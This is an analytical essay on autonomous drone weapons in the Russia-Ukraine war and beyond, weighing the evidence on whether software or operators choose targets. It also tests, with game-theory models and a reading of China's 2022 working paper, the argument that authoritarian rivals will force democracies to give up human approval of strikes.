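Accounts of the strike agree that people chose the petrol station but disagree about what the software chose. McAuliffe writes in Salon that operators selected the station as the target area and the software only "picked the final aim point", which she calls a less comprehensive form of autonomous targeting than the V2U's. Hindustan Times says that operators designated no target and left the drone to find something in a category it had learned. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim".

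The disagreement is about what counts as the target. If the target was the petrol station, the propane tanks were just the part that would burn best, and the software did roughly what a guided missile does when it aims for the engine of an armoured vehicle that the missile's crew has picked. The Pentagon would then have grounds to call the drone semi-autonomous. If the target was a propane tank, the station was only where the search began, and the drone was an autonomous weapon.

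These readings differ on what the drone would have done if the station had had no propane tanks. If it would have crashed into the forecourt or broken off, the operators' choice of station governed the attack. If it would have flown on until its camera found a tank elsewhere, perhaps behind a restaurant, the category governed it. The answer depends on how tightly the code confined the search, which none of these accounts reports. The aim-point reading seems slightly better supported, because operators evidently picked that station and sent the drones to it. But Gwara Media's *Russia outperforms Ukraine in AI-driven drone warfare, expert says* (2026) relays Beskrestnov's statement that AI-driven V2Us had attacked petrol stations in Kharkiv in May. If Russia can reuse a target profile from city to city, it could easily send drones out with much vaguer instructions.

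Castellanos-Jankiewicz's phrase is right about the victims but doesn't help classify the attack. On either reading, the software didn't choose the three people or the place where they died. The Insider reports that the drone failed to get round a building on its way in, which can also happen with a piloted drone. However, a pilot might have seen the people and turned away, while this drone was looking for tanks. The operators and their commanders were responsible for deciding whether a petrol station in a city was a lawful target, and they made that decision before launch.

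### Routine terminal guidance

The operator of an ordinary Molniya, a cheap aircraft of foam and plywood, uses its camera to lock on to a target. The software then keeps the drone pointed at that patch of the picture, even if jamming cuts the link. According to CSIS, the software follows contrast and movement and cannot distinguish a tank from a tractor. All the mass-produced versions carry it, and Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of the Molniya-2 model in September 2025 alone. The autonomous version has much the same airframe and also carries a camera, but its software must recognise a category of object because no operator marks the target.

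This kind of terminal guidance has been spreading for some time. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* dates machine vision on Russia's Lancet-3 drone to the second half of 2023 and Ukrainian demonstrations of it to March 2024. McAuliffe describes a Ukrainian drone that lost its link in November 2025 on the way to what was probably a Russian tank. An operator had already selected the target, and the drone completed the attack.

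In September 2026 Ukraine's Ministry of Defence announced in *Ministry of Defence and Brave1 conduct large-scale testing of drones* that successful strikes "using AI guidance" had increased tenfold since the start of the year. It gave no starting figure or formal definition, but the test it described indicates what it meant. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, detect and lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away, and hit it while the pilot's hands were off the controls. Six of the seven companies that took part hit the target at least twice in three attempts. The ministry said that a human still decides whether to strike.

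Without a starting figure, it is hard to tell from the tenfold increase how common AI guidance has become. Hodunova (2026) reports in *Ukrainian drone units strike over 1 million targets since start of 2026* that the ministry counted 105,800 successful drone strikes of all kinds in January and 200,218 in June. If 1% of the January strikes used AI guidance, a tenfold increase would bring the number to about 10,600, or 5% of the June total. If the January share was 10%, the same increase would bring it to more than half.

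The ministry's other figures count systems with different functions together. In August it said that its forces used more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision to help strike targets. UNN's *More than 70 artificial intelligence systems help the Defense Forces strike targets* says such systems navigate without GPS, detect enemy equipment and soldiers, and stay locked on a target after the drone loses contact with its operator. The ministry wants all its drones at the front to have this technology, but that wouldn't make all of them autonomous weapons, since operators can still choose the targets.

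### Ukraine's longer-range drones

Terminal guidance is harder to distinguish from target selection when a drone flies far beyond the front. Ukraine's Hornet, made by the American company Perennial Autonomy, has a range of more than 200 kilometres. A defence source told the military publisher Janes that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 of them against targets inside Russia in three months, and that most of the strikes used AI "guidance and targeting". Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, adds that the drone's optical system is designed to detect, track and engage targets autonomously.

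Nick Brown, a weapons expert at Janes, told the BBC that Ukraine can launch hundreds of Hornets towards "a rough target area" and use AI to direct them onto military targets "as they find them" (Teslova, 2026, *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines*). If no person approves each target, the Hornet is an autonomous weapon, and Ukraine is using it on a much larger scale than anyone has reported for the V2U.

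The ministry's assurance that a human decides might still be true. Crews may have a video link to at least some of the drones and approve each attack, or the ministry may regard the launch as the decision. Neither the source's figures nor Brown's description shows which is true. *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports the ministry as saying that AI in its mid-range drones helps to "identify targets during the final phase of flight", which is compatible with both explanations.

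Mykhailo Fedorov, who resigned as defence minister in July 2026, said that month that Ukraine had carried out strikes in occupied Crimea with a drone that chooses its own targets and has no radio link to a pilot. He gave no date for the strikes and said the drone was not in mass production, according to McAuliffe. Meduza, which describes the strikes as tests, says there are no reports of deaths from them. A minister has less to gain than a manufacturer from exaggerating such a claim, particularly since his ministry was assuring the public that humans make the decisions. So both Russia and Ukraine have tried such weapons in this war.

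### Wreckage, video and makers' statements

If a drone's wreckage has no antenna or modem, investigators can tell that nobody was steering it at the end. Wreckage is much less useful for establishing who chose the target, because a drone with terminal guidance and one that selects its own targets can have the same airframe, camera and computer, and differ only in their software. Investigators could read the software from Zaporizhzhia only because the Russians had left it unencrypted, and they may not make that mistake again. Beskrestnov found that one intercepted autonomous Molniya had a separate circuit that sets off the explosive when someone opens the top cover, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia's AI drone can't be jammed or detected* (2026).

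Investigators also see an unrepresentative sample, because they learn more from drones that crashed, failed to explode or were brought down by the defenders than from those that hit their targets. Even when they can read a drone's code, they can learn from it only which objects the drone was able to attack. To find out why it dived at a particular car, they would need the orders its crew entered before launch, and a record of what its camera matched and the software's confidence score. None of the accounts of these cases mentions investigators recovering such a record.

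Video can sometimes disprove a claim of autonomy. Reports credited Russia's Lancet with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones, which suggested that AI was steering it in the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who watched the footage for CSIS thought the Lancet's path looked more like that of a drone flown by a person. Kyiv Post reports that Ukraine's military intelligence also says operators guide the Lancet in real time. Proving autonomy from video is harder. A steady dive onto a truck looks the same whether a person marked the truck or the software found it, and footage from the ground doesn't show what was on any operator's screen.

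A drone that has cut its link also sends no pictures back, so the side that launched it may know little more than its victims about what its camera showed. This limits what even an honest maker can report. Kokhanovskyy can say what instructions the drones near Chasiv Yar received, and the piloted drones that followed could look for bodies. But unless the attacking drones stored their pictures and someone recovered them, he can't know whether they attacked those soldiers because the software recognised them as people or because it misidentified something beside them as a target.

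## The argument that authoritarian rivals will force democracies to give up control

Russia and Ukraine have each sent out drones that seem to have chosen their own targets, and falling behind would be risky for either. By the same reasoning, the competition argument holds that any democracy whose authoritarian rival is willing to drop human control will have to drop it too. American officials and analysts have made parts of this argument since at least 2015. The official who supplied its central idea, however, thought that the side that kept its people involved would win.

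### Robert Work's hypothesis

In a speech on 14 December 2015 at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, US deputy defense secretary Robert Work described the "third offset", a plan to use AI and autonomy to restore an American military lead that Russia and China were eroding. CNAS published the speech as *Remarks by Defense Deputy Secretary Robert Work* (2015). Work quoted Russia's chief of the general staff, Valery Gerasimov, who had said that a fully robotic unit able to fight independently might soon exist. He then offered the hypothesis that authoritarian regimes will "naturally gravitate towards totally automated solutions" because they see people as the weak link. As evidence, he said that Soviet planners had meant their network of sensors and long-range weapons to be completely automatic.

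Work did not conclude that the United States would have to follow. He expected people who had grown up in a democracy, helped by machines, to beat the automated force. He hoped that rivals would copy the American approach, because armies that gave junior officers more initiative might become more democratic. He thought only humans should decide to use lethal force, except in defence against attacks too fast for people to respond to.

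He had given a reason for this confidence a month earlier, in a conversation recorded in the U.S. Department of Defense's *Reagan Defense Forum* transcript. He said that automated systems rely on algorithms built from old data, whereas a thinking enemy keeps changing its strategy. He also cited a 2005 chess tournament in which two amateurs with three personal computers beat both grandmasters and supercomputers. His point about old data is still reasonable, but the chess example is outdated because the best programs are now so strong that a human partner adds little.

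Work was less certain at a later *Washington Post* event. "We will not delegate lethal authority to a machine to make a decision," he said, according to the Daily Herald's *The killer robot threat*, but he added that other countries might, and that the Pentagon hadn't "fully figured out" the issue. He also suggested that autonomous weapons might appeal to authoritarian rulers because they would keep the power to act in the hands of a few leaders. In fiscal year 2017 the US Air Force commissioned research from RAND, an American research organisation, on whether ethical or cultural limits on military AI left China, Russia or the United States open to exploitation.

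### From the AI commission to the present

Work later became vice-chair of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a government-appointed panel led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Its final report, published in March 2021, included a chapter called *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*. By then the emphasis had moved from winning with human-machine teams to resisting a ban. The NSCAI opposed a global ban and found little evidence that America's competitors had equally rigorous procedures for designing such weapons responsibly and using them lawfully. It wrote that any Russian or Chinese commitments "likely would be empty ones" (quoted in The Next Web, 2021). According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers*, the commission reasoned that a treaty would therefore deny these weapons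 to the United States and its allies.

Work also made a humanitarian case for autonomous weapons, saying he expected them to make fewer mistakes in battle than people do (Dastin and Dave, 2021, *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*). In November 2021 he told Axios that the side with the best algorithms would have "a decisive advantage" (*An insider's view of "algorithmic warfare"*, 2021).

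Even so, the commission called autonomous weapons lawful only if a human commander or operator had authorised their use. That condition is loose, because authorising use could mean approving each target or only the launch. But an argument against signing a ban is still far from an argument for giving up human approval, since a state that refuses to sign can still choose not to build the weapons.

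Paul Scharre, who had led the drafting of the Pentagon's original directive, focused on the dangers of the same rivalry and treated it as something states might manage. In the week the report appeared, he chaired a discussion and opened by asking about reducing the strategic risks of these weapons (CNAS, 2021). Earlier that year, he and a colleague had published a study of confidence-building measures, the steps rivals take to reassure each other.

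Philip Breedlove, a retired American general who once commanded NATO's forces, was more pessimistic in an interview with The Cipher Brief, apparently from 2024. He said that China, Russia and North Korea would not care about collateral damage, and that the West's opponents often break their agreements with it. But he also said that truly autonomous weapons do not exist, because people train them, launch them and choose the area and the kind of target. By that definition, much of what the Pentagon calls autonomous would still count as under human control, and democracies could adopt it to keep up with rivals without giving up control.

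In recent work, *The Autonomous Arsenal in Defense of Taiwan*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, comes closest to making the full argument. The study, which covers events up to December 2024, calls fully autonomous weapons "necessary" to support an American defence of the island. In August 2026, Small Wars Journal wrote that the reported Ukrainian test near Chasiv Yar raised "a pressing question for Washington". The example does not fit the competition argument well, because the country that had reportedly gone ahead was a democracy that the United States supports.

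### Four premises

Put together, these writers supply an argument with four premises:

1. Removing human approval gives a large military advantage.
2. Authoritarian rivals will take that advantage.
3. No agreement can stop them.
4. A democracy that keeps human approval would then lose.

None of the people above defends all four claims. Work thought in 2015 that the side with the better people would prevail, and the commission never said that human approval had to be dropped. Establishing whether rivals accept less human control requires evidence about those states, and whether a treaty could restrain them depends largely on verification. The claims that autonomy brings a large advantage and that the side without it would lose are military claims and need to be tested separately.

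Any such test should measure only what a state gains by letting the weapon choose its targets, because the competition argument depends on that advantage alone. A democracy that requires a person to choose whom or what to attack can still use terminal guidance, planning software, coordination among drones and automatic missile defence. The test should therefore compare drones that pick their own targets with human-approved weapons that have this automation. Drones that pick their own targets will easily outperform those that pilots fly by hand through jamming, but that comparison would include gains a democracy could get while keeping human approval.

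### Speed

Most of Work's examples of machine speed in 2015 involved defending against cyberattacks, electronic attacks, and missiles "screaming in at you at Mach 6". Near the sea's surface, Mach 6 is about two kilometres per second. If a ship's radar first detects such a missile 40 kilometres away, the crew has about 20 seconds, too little time to assess one missile properly, let alone a dozen.

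Armed forces already have automatic defences against incoming missiles and rockets, and the Pentagon's directive makes special allowance for them. Work pointed out that Israel's Iron Dome calculates which rockets will land on open ground and does not intercept them. A democracy can automate all of this and still require a person to approve every attack on a vehicle or a soldier, and a rival that drops that requirement does not get better at shooting down missiles.

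In attacks on ground targets, the most obvious speed problem is radio delay. According to CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by Kateryna Bondar, a pilot's picture and commands can lag by two or three seconds. A truck moving at 60 kilometres an hour covers 33 to 50 metres in that time, so a pilot who steers by the picture will often miss. Terminal guidance avoids this delay because a computer on the drone does the steering. Manufacturers told Bondar that the VGI-9, one of Ukraine's most widely used targeting systems, can hit vehicles moving at up to 80 kilometres an hour once the pilot has locked on to them.

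That leaves the seconds a person takes to see and mark a target. This delay matters if the target is visible only briefly, as when a truck crosses a gap between two woods. A pilot who is already watching the gap can mark the truck almost at once. If one person is watching thirty gaps, the truck will probably get away, but having more people watching would solve that.

Fights between drones are faster still. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, plans sentry drones that would wait in front of a trench, watch the sky, and launch themselves at incoming attack drones. A person might be too slow here too, but the target is an uncrewed drone, and the sentry drones would serve the same purpose as a ship's missile defence.

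The NSCAI warned that AI would "compress decision time frames" until people could not respond quickly enough alone, according to the BBC's *Biden urged to back AI weapons to counter China and Russia threats*. Across a whole campaign, though, finding targets and checking information take most of the time, and software can shorten that work without changing the human approval step. Ukraine's network of acoustic sensors, Zvook, typically puts an approaching drone or missile on commanders' screens within 12 seconds. The greater danger is that human approval remains in place but becomes little more than a formality. Axios doubted that commanders would feel free to reject a machine's recommendations in a war fought at the machine's pace, and also noted that speed can make a conflict escalate out of control.

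### Jamming and the CSIS hit rates

Jamming is a better reason for autonomy, and most of the evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. According to Bondar, Russia uses portable jammers to protect valuable equipment within a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, and large generators to disrupt signals over much wider areas. Even without jamming, hills and buildings can break a drone's link to its operator as it descends.

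Terminal guidance works well against a portable jammer because the pilot can mark a tank while the drone is still well outside the jammed zone. Bondar reports that software can now recognise a target from about a kilometre away in combat and up to two kilometres in ideal conditions, compared with 300 metres previously. The drone flies the last few hundred metres without a link, after the pilot has made the targeting decision.

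Bondar's study is also the source of the best-known figures on the benefits of autonomy, which it reports raises a drone's rate of successful strikes from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Breaking Defense (2025) repeated the figures the day the study came out in March 2025, along with Bondar's statement that the drones become three or four times as likely to succeed.

These figures deserve some caution because they come from interviews. Bondar says that several people from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed that the numbers were correct, but she gives no count of flights or other data. Some of the companies she interviewed sell the technology. People in the same small industry may also have heard the estimate from one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than separate measurements.

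The arithmetic is also imprecise. An increase from 15 to 75 percent, the middle of each range, is five-fold. "Three- or four-fold" fits only if the starting rate is close to 20 percent. Elsewhere in the study, operators say that small, cheap drones usually succeed in 10 to 15 percent of missions, but that highly skilled pilots succeed in 30 to 50 percent. For those pilots, 70 to 80 percent would be 1.4 to 2.7 times their current rate. Much of the benefit therefore comes from letting novices fly as well as experts or better, which matters a great deal to an army short of experts.

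It is also unclear what counts as a success. Bondar says the drones reach a "reasonable radius", so that one will probably hit a tank but not necessarily where the armour is thin. She does not say whether the 70 to 80 percent accounts for drones that crashed or that the enemy shot down before the pilot could lock on. Her statement that one or two drones now do the work of eight or nine may be the same estimate in another form rather than independent support for it, since an army needs about eight drones for each hit at a success rate of 12 percent and 1.3 at 75 percent.

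Even if the figures are roughly right, they don't measure the advantage of removing human approval, which the competition argument depends on. Bondar defines last-mile navigation as guidance that takes over once the drone is within sight of the target and the operator has confirmed it, and she writes that engagement decisions in Ukraine remained with people. The jump from 15 to 75 percent is therefore the gain from last-mile navigation with human approval still in place. Even a perfect autonomous weapon could raise the rate only from 75 to 100 percent, an improvement of a third. A real one would gain less, because wind, decoys and poor visibility cause misses whether a person or the weapon chooses the target.

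Terminal guidance has also spread considerably since Bondar's study. Trench Art, a newsletter on the war, says that short-range drones began to get it on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range ones in 2026, and that it "largely solved" the jamming problem. The newsletter is enthusiastic about the technology and may overstate its success, but the spread is plausible. The Institute for the Study of War noted in 2025 that machine learning is easiest to put into drones for predictable, specific tasks that need little computing power, citing terminal guidance as an example.

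#### Where guidance is not enough

Terminal guidance does not help if the operator never sees the target. This happens when jamming extends much farther than the drone's camera can see, or when the target is far beyond radio range.

Even then, a weapon does not need to choose its own target if the target is stationary, such as an oil refinery, because people can choose it long before launch. Ukraine's long-range drones navigate by camera across a 60-kilometre belt of Russian electronic warfare along the border, often following routes with more than 1,000 waypoints. One operator told Bondar that he receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages for each mission, with a detailed analysis of the target.

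Mobile targets are harder, but there are ways to reach them despite jamming. Some Ukrainian units have gone back to controlling drones by wire, as the Belfer Center notes, because nobody can jam a wire. A drone with better radio equipment can sometimes get through as well. Shield AI, an American company, told CSIS that in 2024 its V-BAT reconnaissance drone withstood seven powerful jammers at a Ukrainian test range. On a later flight it went 95 kilometres into contested territory, found a Russian air-defence battery, and sent back the coordinates for a rocket strike. Although this is the company's account of its own demonstration, it does show that a human can sometimes choose a mobile target deep in jammed territory. But Shield AI could make only 120 of the aircraft a year at the time, whereas Ukraine built nearly two million drones of all kinds in 2024.

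Letting cheap drones find mobile targets on their own offers a real military advantage where no affordable communications link survives. Ukraine may already be exploiting this advantage with its Hornets. But it is limited to such missions, and nobody has published figures showing how large it is.

### Taiwan

A war over Taiwan would involve many missions of that kind, which is why the Belfer Center's study makes the strongest available case for autonomy. The study predicts that China would jam communications so heavily that people could not control weapons near the island. It cites war games in which the United States loses dozens of ships and uses up its long-range munitions within a week. Thousands of expendable drones might operate closer to the Chinese coast and spread China's defences thin. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, which began in August 2023, was meant to supply them.

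The paper also argues that better defences make autonomy more urgent, because jamming and false GPS signals had made Ukraine's drones less effective since late summer 2024. Terminal guidance and navigation by camera have since helped drones overcome this sort of jamming, which weakens that part of the case.

The study itself estimates that the autonomous weapons Taiwan would need are at least five years from operational use, partly because intelligence on Chinese exercises supplies too little data to train them. Yet it plans around 2027, the year by which American officials believe China wants to be able to invade. Simple autonomous drones have appeared in Ukraine in less than five years, but recognising a petrol station's tanks is much easier than crossing a wide stretch of sea and picking the right ship out of a fleet. If the five-year estimate is right, neither side's choice about human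 control will decide a war in the next few years.

They also think the risk of escalation and the opacity of the software would make the United States unlikely to use such weapons against a blockade, which they consider China's most likely strategy. Their description of a blockade provides another reason. Much of the pressure would come from China's coast guard, maritime safety agency and maritime militia. Software would have difficulty telling many of those vessels from civilian ones, and sinking one might start the war that the blockade was designed to avoid.

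In the remaining scenario, a full invasion of Taiwan, autonomous weapons could matter greatly because landing ships and their escorts would be moving, jamming would be severe, and a few hours might settle the outcome. But the Red Cross would still allow such weapons to attack warships at sea. Because commercial ships use the strait, tight limits on where and for how long the weapons operate would be essential. A democracy could build weapons for this purpose and still require a person to approve every attack on land. Taiwan is therefore a good argument for a narrow exception to human control, but not for dropping it in general.

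### Numbers

The last supposed advantage of autonomy is that it lets a small force use many weapons. If every drone needs its own skilled pilot, the number of pilots limits the number of attacks. This matters enormously for Ukraine because Russia has far more soldiers. Officers and manufacturers told Bondar that their central aim was to take people out of direct combat.

But most of the pilot's effort goes on flying, and choosing a target takes much less time than flying to it. Bondar reports that soldiers can learn to use a drone with autonomous functions in 30 minutes to a day, and one of the guidance modules she describes costs only $50 to $100. Software that coordinates a group of drones saves even more labour. In 2015, when a single drone could need several operators, Work wanted one mission commander to direct a whole swarm.

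By a rough calculation, few people would be needed to approve every drone strike. Ukraine's defence ministry counted 200,218 successful drone strikes in June 2026, or about 278 an hour. If only one attempt in five succeeded, there were about 1,390 attempts an hour. If those attempts were evenly spaced and a person spent 30 seconds approving each, 12 people on duty could approve them all. If each approval took ten minutes, long enough to look at the surroundings and check other information, about 230 people would be needed on duty, from an army of hundreds of thousands.

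Drones do not reach their targets at an even rate. If 300 arrived within five minutes, approving each strike in 30 seconds would take 30 people, each of whom would need working video or images from the drones. That is still feasible for a planned attack. It gets much harder if the drones are spread over a large area and the enemy is jamming them, so large numbers strengthen the case for autonomy mainly where the communications link is already bad.

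Breedlove expects America's opponents to gain a different advantage in numbers. He thinks they will not pay for the ability to recognise when *not* to strike, so their weapons will be cheaper and they can buy more. But this saving comes from caring less about mistakes, and a state could make the same saving while people still chose the targets, if they chose carelessly. Giving up human approval would not help a democracy match that saving unless it were also willing to hit more of the wrong targets.

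### Would the side that keeps approval lose?

The competition argument holds only if a democracy would do better by dropping approval once a rival has dropped it. If the rival gains something by dropping approval, the democracy's position gets worse, but that doesn't show that the democracy would improve its position by doing the same.

Two cheap defenses, radio detectors and jamming of the control link, do not work against drones that send no radio signal, like those Russia sent to Zaporizhzhia. Defenders cannot make up for this loss by making their own drones autonomous. They need interceptors, guns, nets, or something like the high-power microwave weapons that General Erik Kurilla, then head of US Central Command, recommended to the Senate against swarms. All of these work equally well for a country that requires human approval for its own attacks on people.

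Imitation helps only if the democracy can use autonomy to do comparable damage in return, against targets it cannot otherwise reach, namely mobile ones behind heavy jamming. If a war depended on hitting such targets, a state that insisted on human approval of strikes might lose. In most other fighting, drone production, the supply of trained people and the quality of defences probably matter more. No published account of Russia's V2U drone suggests that it has changed the course of a campaign. The V2U is an early weapon and so only weak evidence about later ones, but its record does not support the idea that autonomy is decisive by itself.

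Autonomy can also harm the side that uses it. Gill Pratt, a roboticist who had worked at the Pentagon's research agency, told Defense One in *The Pentagon is Nervous about Russian and Chinese Killer Robots* (2015) that the chance of a machine's mistake making a military situation much worse outweighed the benefit. He was talking about armed ground robots, and software has improved a great deal since then. Work later claimed the opposite, that autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes than people. Which of them is right probably depends on the target. Warships in open water are easier for software to find than soldiers in a town, and Bondar found that recognition systems that do well in controlled conditions do worse amid decoys, fog and dense buildings.

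### A game of keeping or dropping control

Game theory helps show which of these disputes matter. In a simple model, two states each choose whether to keep or drop human approval without knowing the other's choice. Each state receives a payoff for each outcome, and higher numbers are better. The table gives three possible sets of payoffs.

| Outcome for a state | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Keeping always pays |
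|---|---|---|---|
| It drops control alone | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both keep control | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both drop control | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It keeps control alone | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The competition argument seems to assume a prisoner's dilemma. If its rival keeps control, a state gets 4 points by giving up control and 3 by keeping it. If the rival gives up control, the state gets 1 by also giving it up and 0 by keeping it. Each state does better by giving up control whatever the other does, so both give it up and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 if they had kept it.

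The *stag hunt* swaps the 4 and the 3, so a state prefers mutual restraint to an advantage over its rival, perhaps because autonomous weapons make serious mistakes or start arms races. Its best choice depends on *p*, the probability it assigns to the rival keeping control. Keeping control has an expected payoff of 4*p*, since the state gets 4 if the rival also keeps it and nothing otherwise. Dropping control has an expected payoff of 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Keeping control is at least as good if 4*p* ≥ 1 + 2*p*, that is, if *p* is at least 50 percent.

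The threshold depends on how bad it is for a state to be the only one that keeps control. If that payoff were −2 instead of 0, a state would have to be at least 75 percent sure that its rival would keep control before doing so itself made sense. Two states that would both rather keep control can therefore give it up because each fears the other will.

In the last column, the payoff for keeping control alone has risen from 0 to 2. A state now gets 4 rather than 3 by keeping control if the rival also keeps it, and 2 rather than 1 if the rival drops it. It should therefore keep control whatever it expects the rival to do.

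#### The comparison that matters most

Someone who accepts that authoritarian rivals will drop control is assuming that *p* is close to zero. On that assumption, the democracy does better by dropping control in both the stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma. In each game it gets 1 by following the rival and 0 by holding out, whatever the payoff for mutual restraint would have been.

The argument then depends on whether keeping control alone is worse than dropping it together. If we change only the payoff for keeping control alone in the prisoner's dilemma, from 0 to 2, a state still does better by dropping control when its rival keeps it (4 against 3), but it now does better by keeping control when its rival drops it (2 against 1). The competition argument fails in this version even though each state is tempted to drop control first, and even if every pessimistic claim about the rival is true.

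Given the evidence on jamming and drone numbers, a state that keeps human approval gets most of the military benefit of autonomy, with fewer of the mistakes, if it has good terminal guidance, many drones and strong defences. For short-range attacks on land, keeping control when a rival gives it up therefore looks better than giving it up too, though nobody has measured this. For hunting moving targets behind heavy jamming, giving it up could well be better. Missile defence hardly affects this choice, because a state can automate it and still require human approval for attacks.

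The payoffs of keeping or dropping human control thus differ between missions, and states can decide separately for each. A disadvantage in one mission gives them no reason to drop control in the others.

#### What the simple game leaves out

Real states choose more than once, which can make restraint possible even in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each state keeps human control until the other drops it, and then drops it for good. A state that drops control first gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, whereas continued restraint brings 3 each time. Restraint is therefore at least as good for a state that values each round at least a third as much as the one before. But this strategy requires each side to see what the other has done, and two drones that look identical may differ in whether a person or software chooses the target.

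The payoffs may also differ between the two states. According to a Belfer Center paper, an arms race in autonomous weapons could favour Beijing, which has more industrial capacity and lower production costs. If so, an outcome in which both states gave up control would be worse for the United States than for China, and Washington would have more reason to avoid it.

Lastly, *p* can change in response to what the United States does. According to the same paper, Replicator will feed a security dilemma, in which each side's attempt to protect itself makes the other feel less safe and build more. In a stag hunt, the expectation that a rival will drop human control can be self-fulfilling. If American officials announce that China will do so, and build their own autonomous weapons on that assumption, Chinese planners have reason to think the United States is less likely to keep control. Once they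 put that likelihood below 50 percent, dropping control becomes China's best choice too, even if its leaders had preferred mutual restraint.

The most useful missing evidence is a published trial in which drones that choose their own targets and drones with terminal guidance attack the same moving targets under the same jamming, with a count of the wrong objects each group hit. Researchers could use it to estimate roughly what a state would gain by being the only one to give up control, and what it would lose by being the only one to keep it. Ukraine's defence ministry, which already tests terminal guidance against moving vehicles, could probably run such a trial.

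## Whether authoritarian states accept less human control

The competition argument rests on the assumption that authoritarian states are more willing than democracies to let weapons choose their own targets. Robert Work predicted this in 2015, because he thought authoritarian rulers see people as the weak link. This is plausible, but a ruler who distrusts his officers may also be reluctant to trust a weapon he can't call back.

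### Why a ruler might want such weapons, or avoid them

Rulers who fear a coup tend to promote officers for loyalty and keep important decisions at the top, a practice political scientists call coup-proofing. Drone pilots are a problem for such rulers because they constantly decide for themselves what to destroy. If headquarters writes the target profile and the drone finds a match by itself, the pilot no longer makes that decision and the leadership has more say over the attack. Leaders who want more control for themselves could therefore accept less human control at the moment of the strike.

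Authoritarian states may also accept less human control because machines don't refuse orders. In 1989 General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the demonstrators in Beijing, though the Chinese Communist Party found other commanders. Armies rarely have trouble persuading soldiers to fire at enemy vehicles, so this reason applies much more to repression at home than to a war with another state.

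Voters, courts and a free press can hold a government accountable when it bombs the wrong building. Russia's and China's governments face much less of this pressure, so an autonomous weapon's mistakes should worry them less. But weak accountability makes careless attacks less risky for a government whether a person or software chooses the target. According to UN figures in KPBS's *Killer robots* (2026), drones caused 80 percent of civilian deaths in Sudan in 2026, and people were still controlling them remotely. A government that doesn't mind killing civilians can do it with human pilots, so its indifference removes an objection to autonomous weapons but doesn't give it a reason to want them.

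Other features of authoritarian rule make such weapons less attractive. A drone with no radio link can't receive new orders, so a leader can't halt its attack during a negotiation or spare a ship after learning whose it is. Leaders who keep decisions to themselves probably value the ability to call off an attack more than most. They may also fear that a machine's mistake will start a fight they didn't choose. An army that seldom fights also has little evidence that its new weapons work, and China's last major war was its invasion of Vietnam in 1979.

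An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations can combine to produce the difference Work hypothesized. Suppose that in 100 attacks a human crew disobeys twice and hits the wrong target three times, while software never disobeys but hits the wrong target six times. An authoritarian ruler who gives each disobedience a weight of 10 and each wrong target a weight of 1 gets a total of 23 for the crew and 6 for the software, so he prefers the software. An elected government might give disobedience a weight of 2 and a wrong target a weight of 10, which makes the totals 34 for the crew and 60 for the software, so it prefers the crew.

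But suppose one of the software's six mistakes is an attack on a warship from a country the ruler badly wanted to keep out of the war, and he counts that mistake as 50. The software's mistakes now add up to 55 for him, so he prefers the crew too.

By this reasoning, authoritarian rulers should be most willing to use autonomous weapons where a mistake can't widen the war. A Russian drone that hits the wrong building in Ukraine kills people in a country Russia is already attacking, while a Chinese swarm that hits the wrong ship near Taiwan could bring the United States into the war. So even if both governments are equally indifferent to civilian deaths, they have different reasons for caution, and what authoritarian states in general will do can't be predicted from theory alone.

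### China's official position

Beijing set out its position most fully in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), which it submitted to the talks in Geneva. It proposed that states prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulate "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five traits:

1. It carries enough explosive, or other means, to kill.
2. No human intervenes in it or controls it during the entire task.
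3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

China suggested a treaty, modelled on the existing ban on blinding lasers, against weapons that have all five characteristics. China would give up almost nothing under such a ban, because hardly any commander would want a weapon that attacks regardless of the target and changes in ways nobody foresaw.

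The version of Russia's V2U drone without a modem would escape the ban because it has only three of the five traits the test requires. It carries explosives, flies without human intervention, and can't be stopped after launch. But it seems to look for particular categories of object rather than attack regardless of target, and nobody has reported that it learns in flight.

Gerald Mako, of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, calls this threshold "remarkably narrow" in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026). He writes that China kept it unchanged through the 2025 talks and that it effectively excludes many autonomous weapons China is developing. In his view, the Chinese position fits human-on-the-loop supervision better than human approval of each attack.

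He is right about the ban, but China's description of acceptable weapons is stricter than his account suggests. They must be "always under human control", and people must be able to suspend them "at any time". A V2U without a modem doesn't meet that condition, so it is neither unacceptable nor acceptable under China's paper. The same is true of any drone that selects its own targets after losing contact with its operator, and these drones matter most to the competition argument. The paper also lets each country choose its own measures for regulating acceptable weapons, so nobody else would check whether China's could be suspended.

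Like China, a group of European states proposed a narrow ban in 2022. It would outlaw weapons that operate "completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command", according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. An army that launches a V2U on a commander's order could argue that the drone has a chain of command. The European proposal also includes regulations, such as a requirement for appropriate human control over other weapons with autonomous functions, but its ban, like China's, might cover very few weapons.

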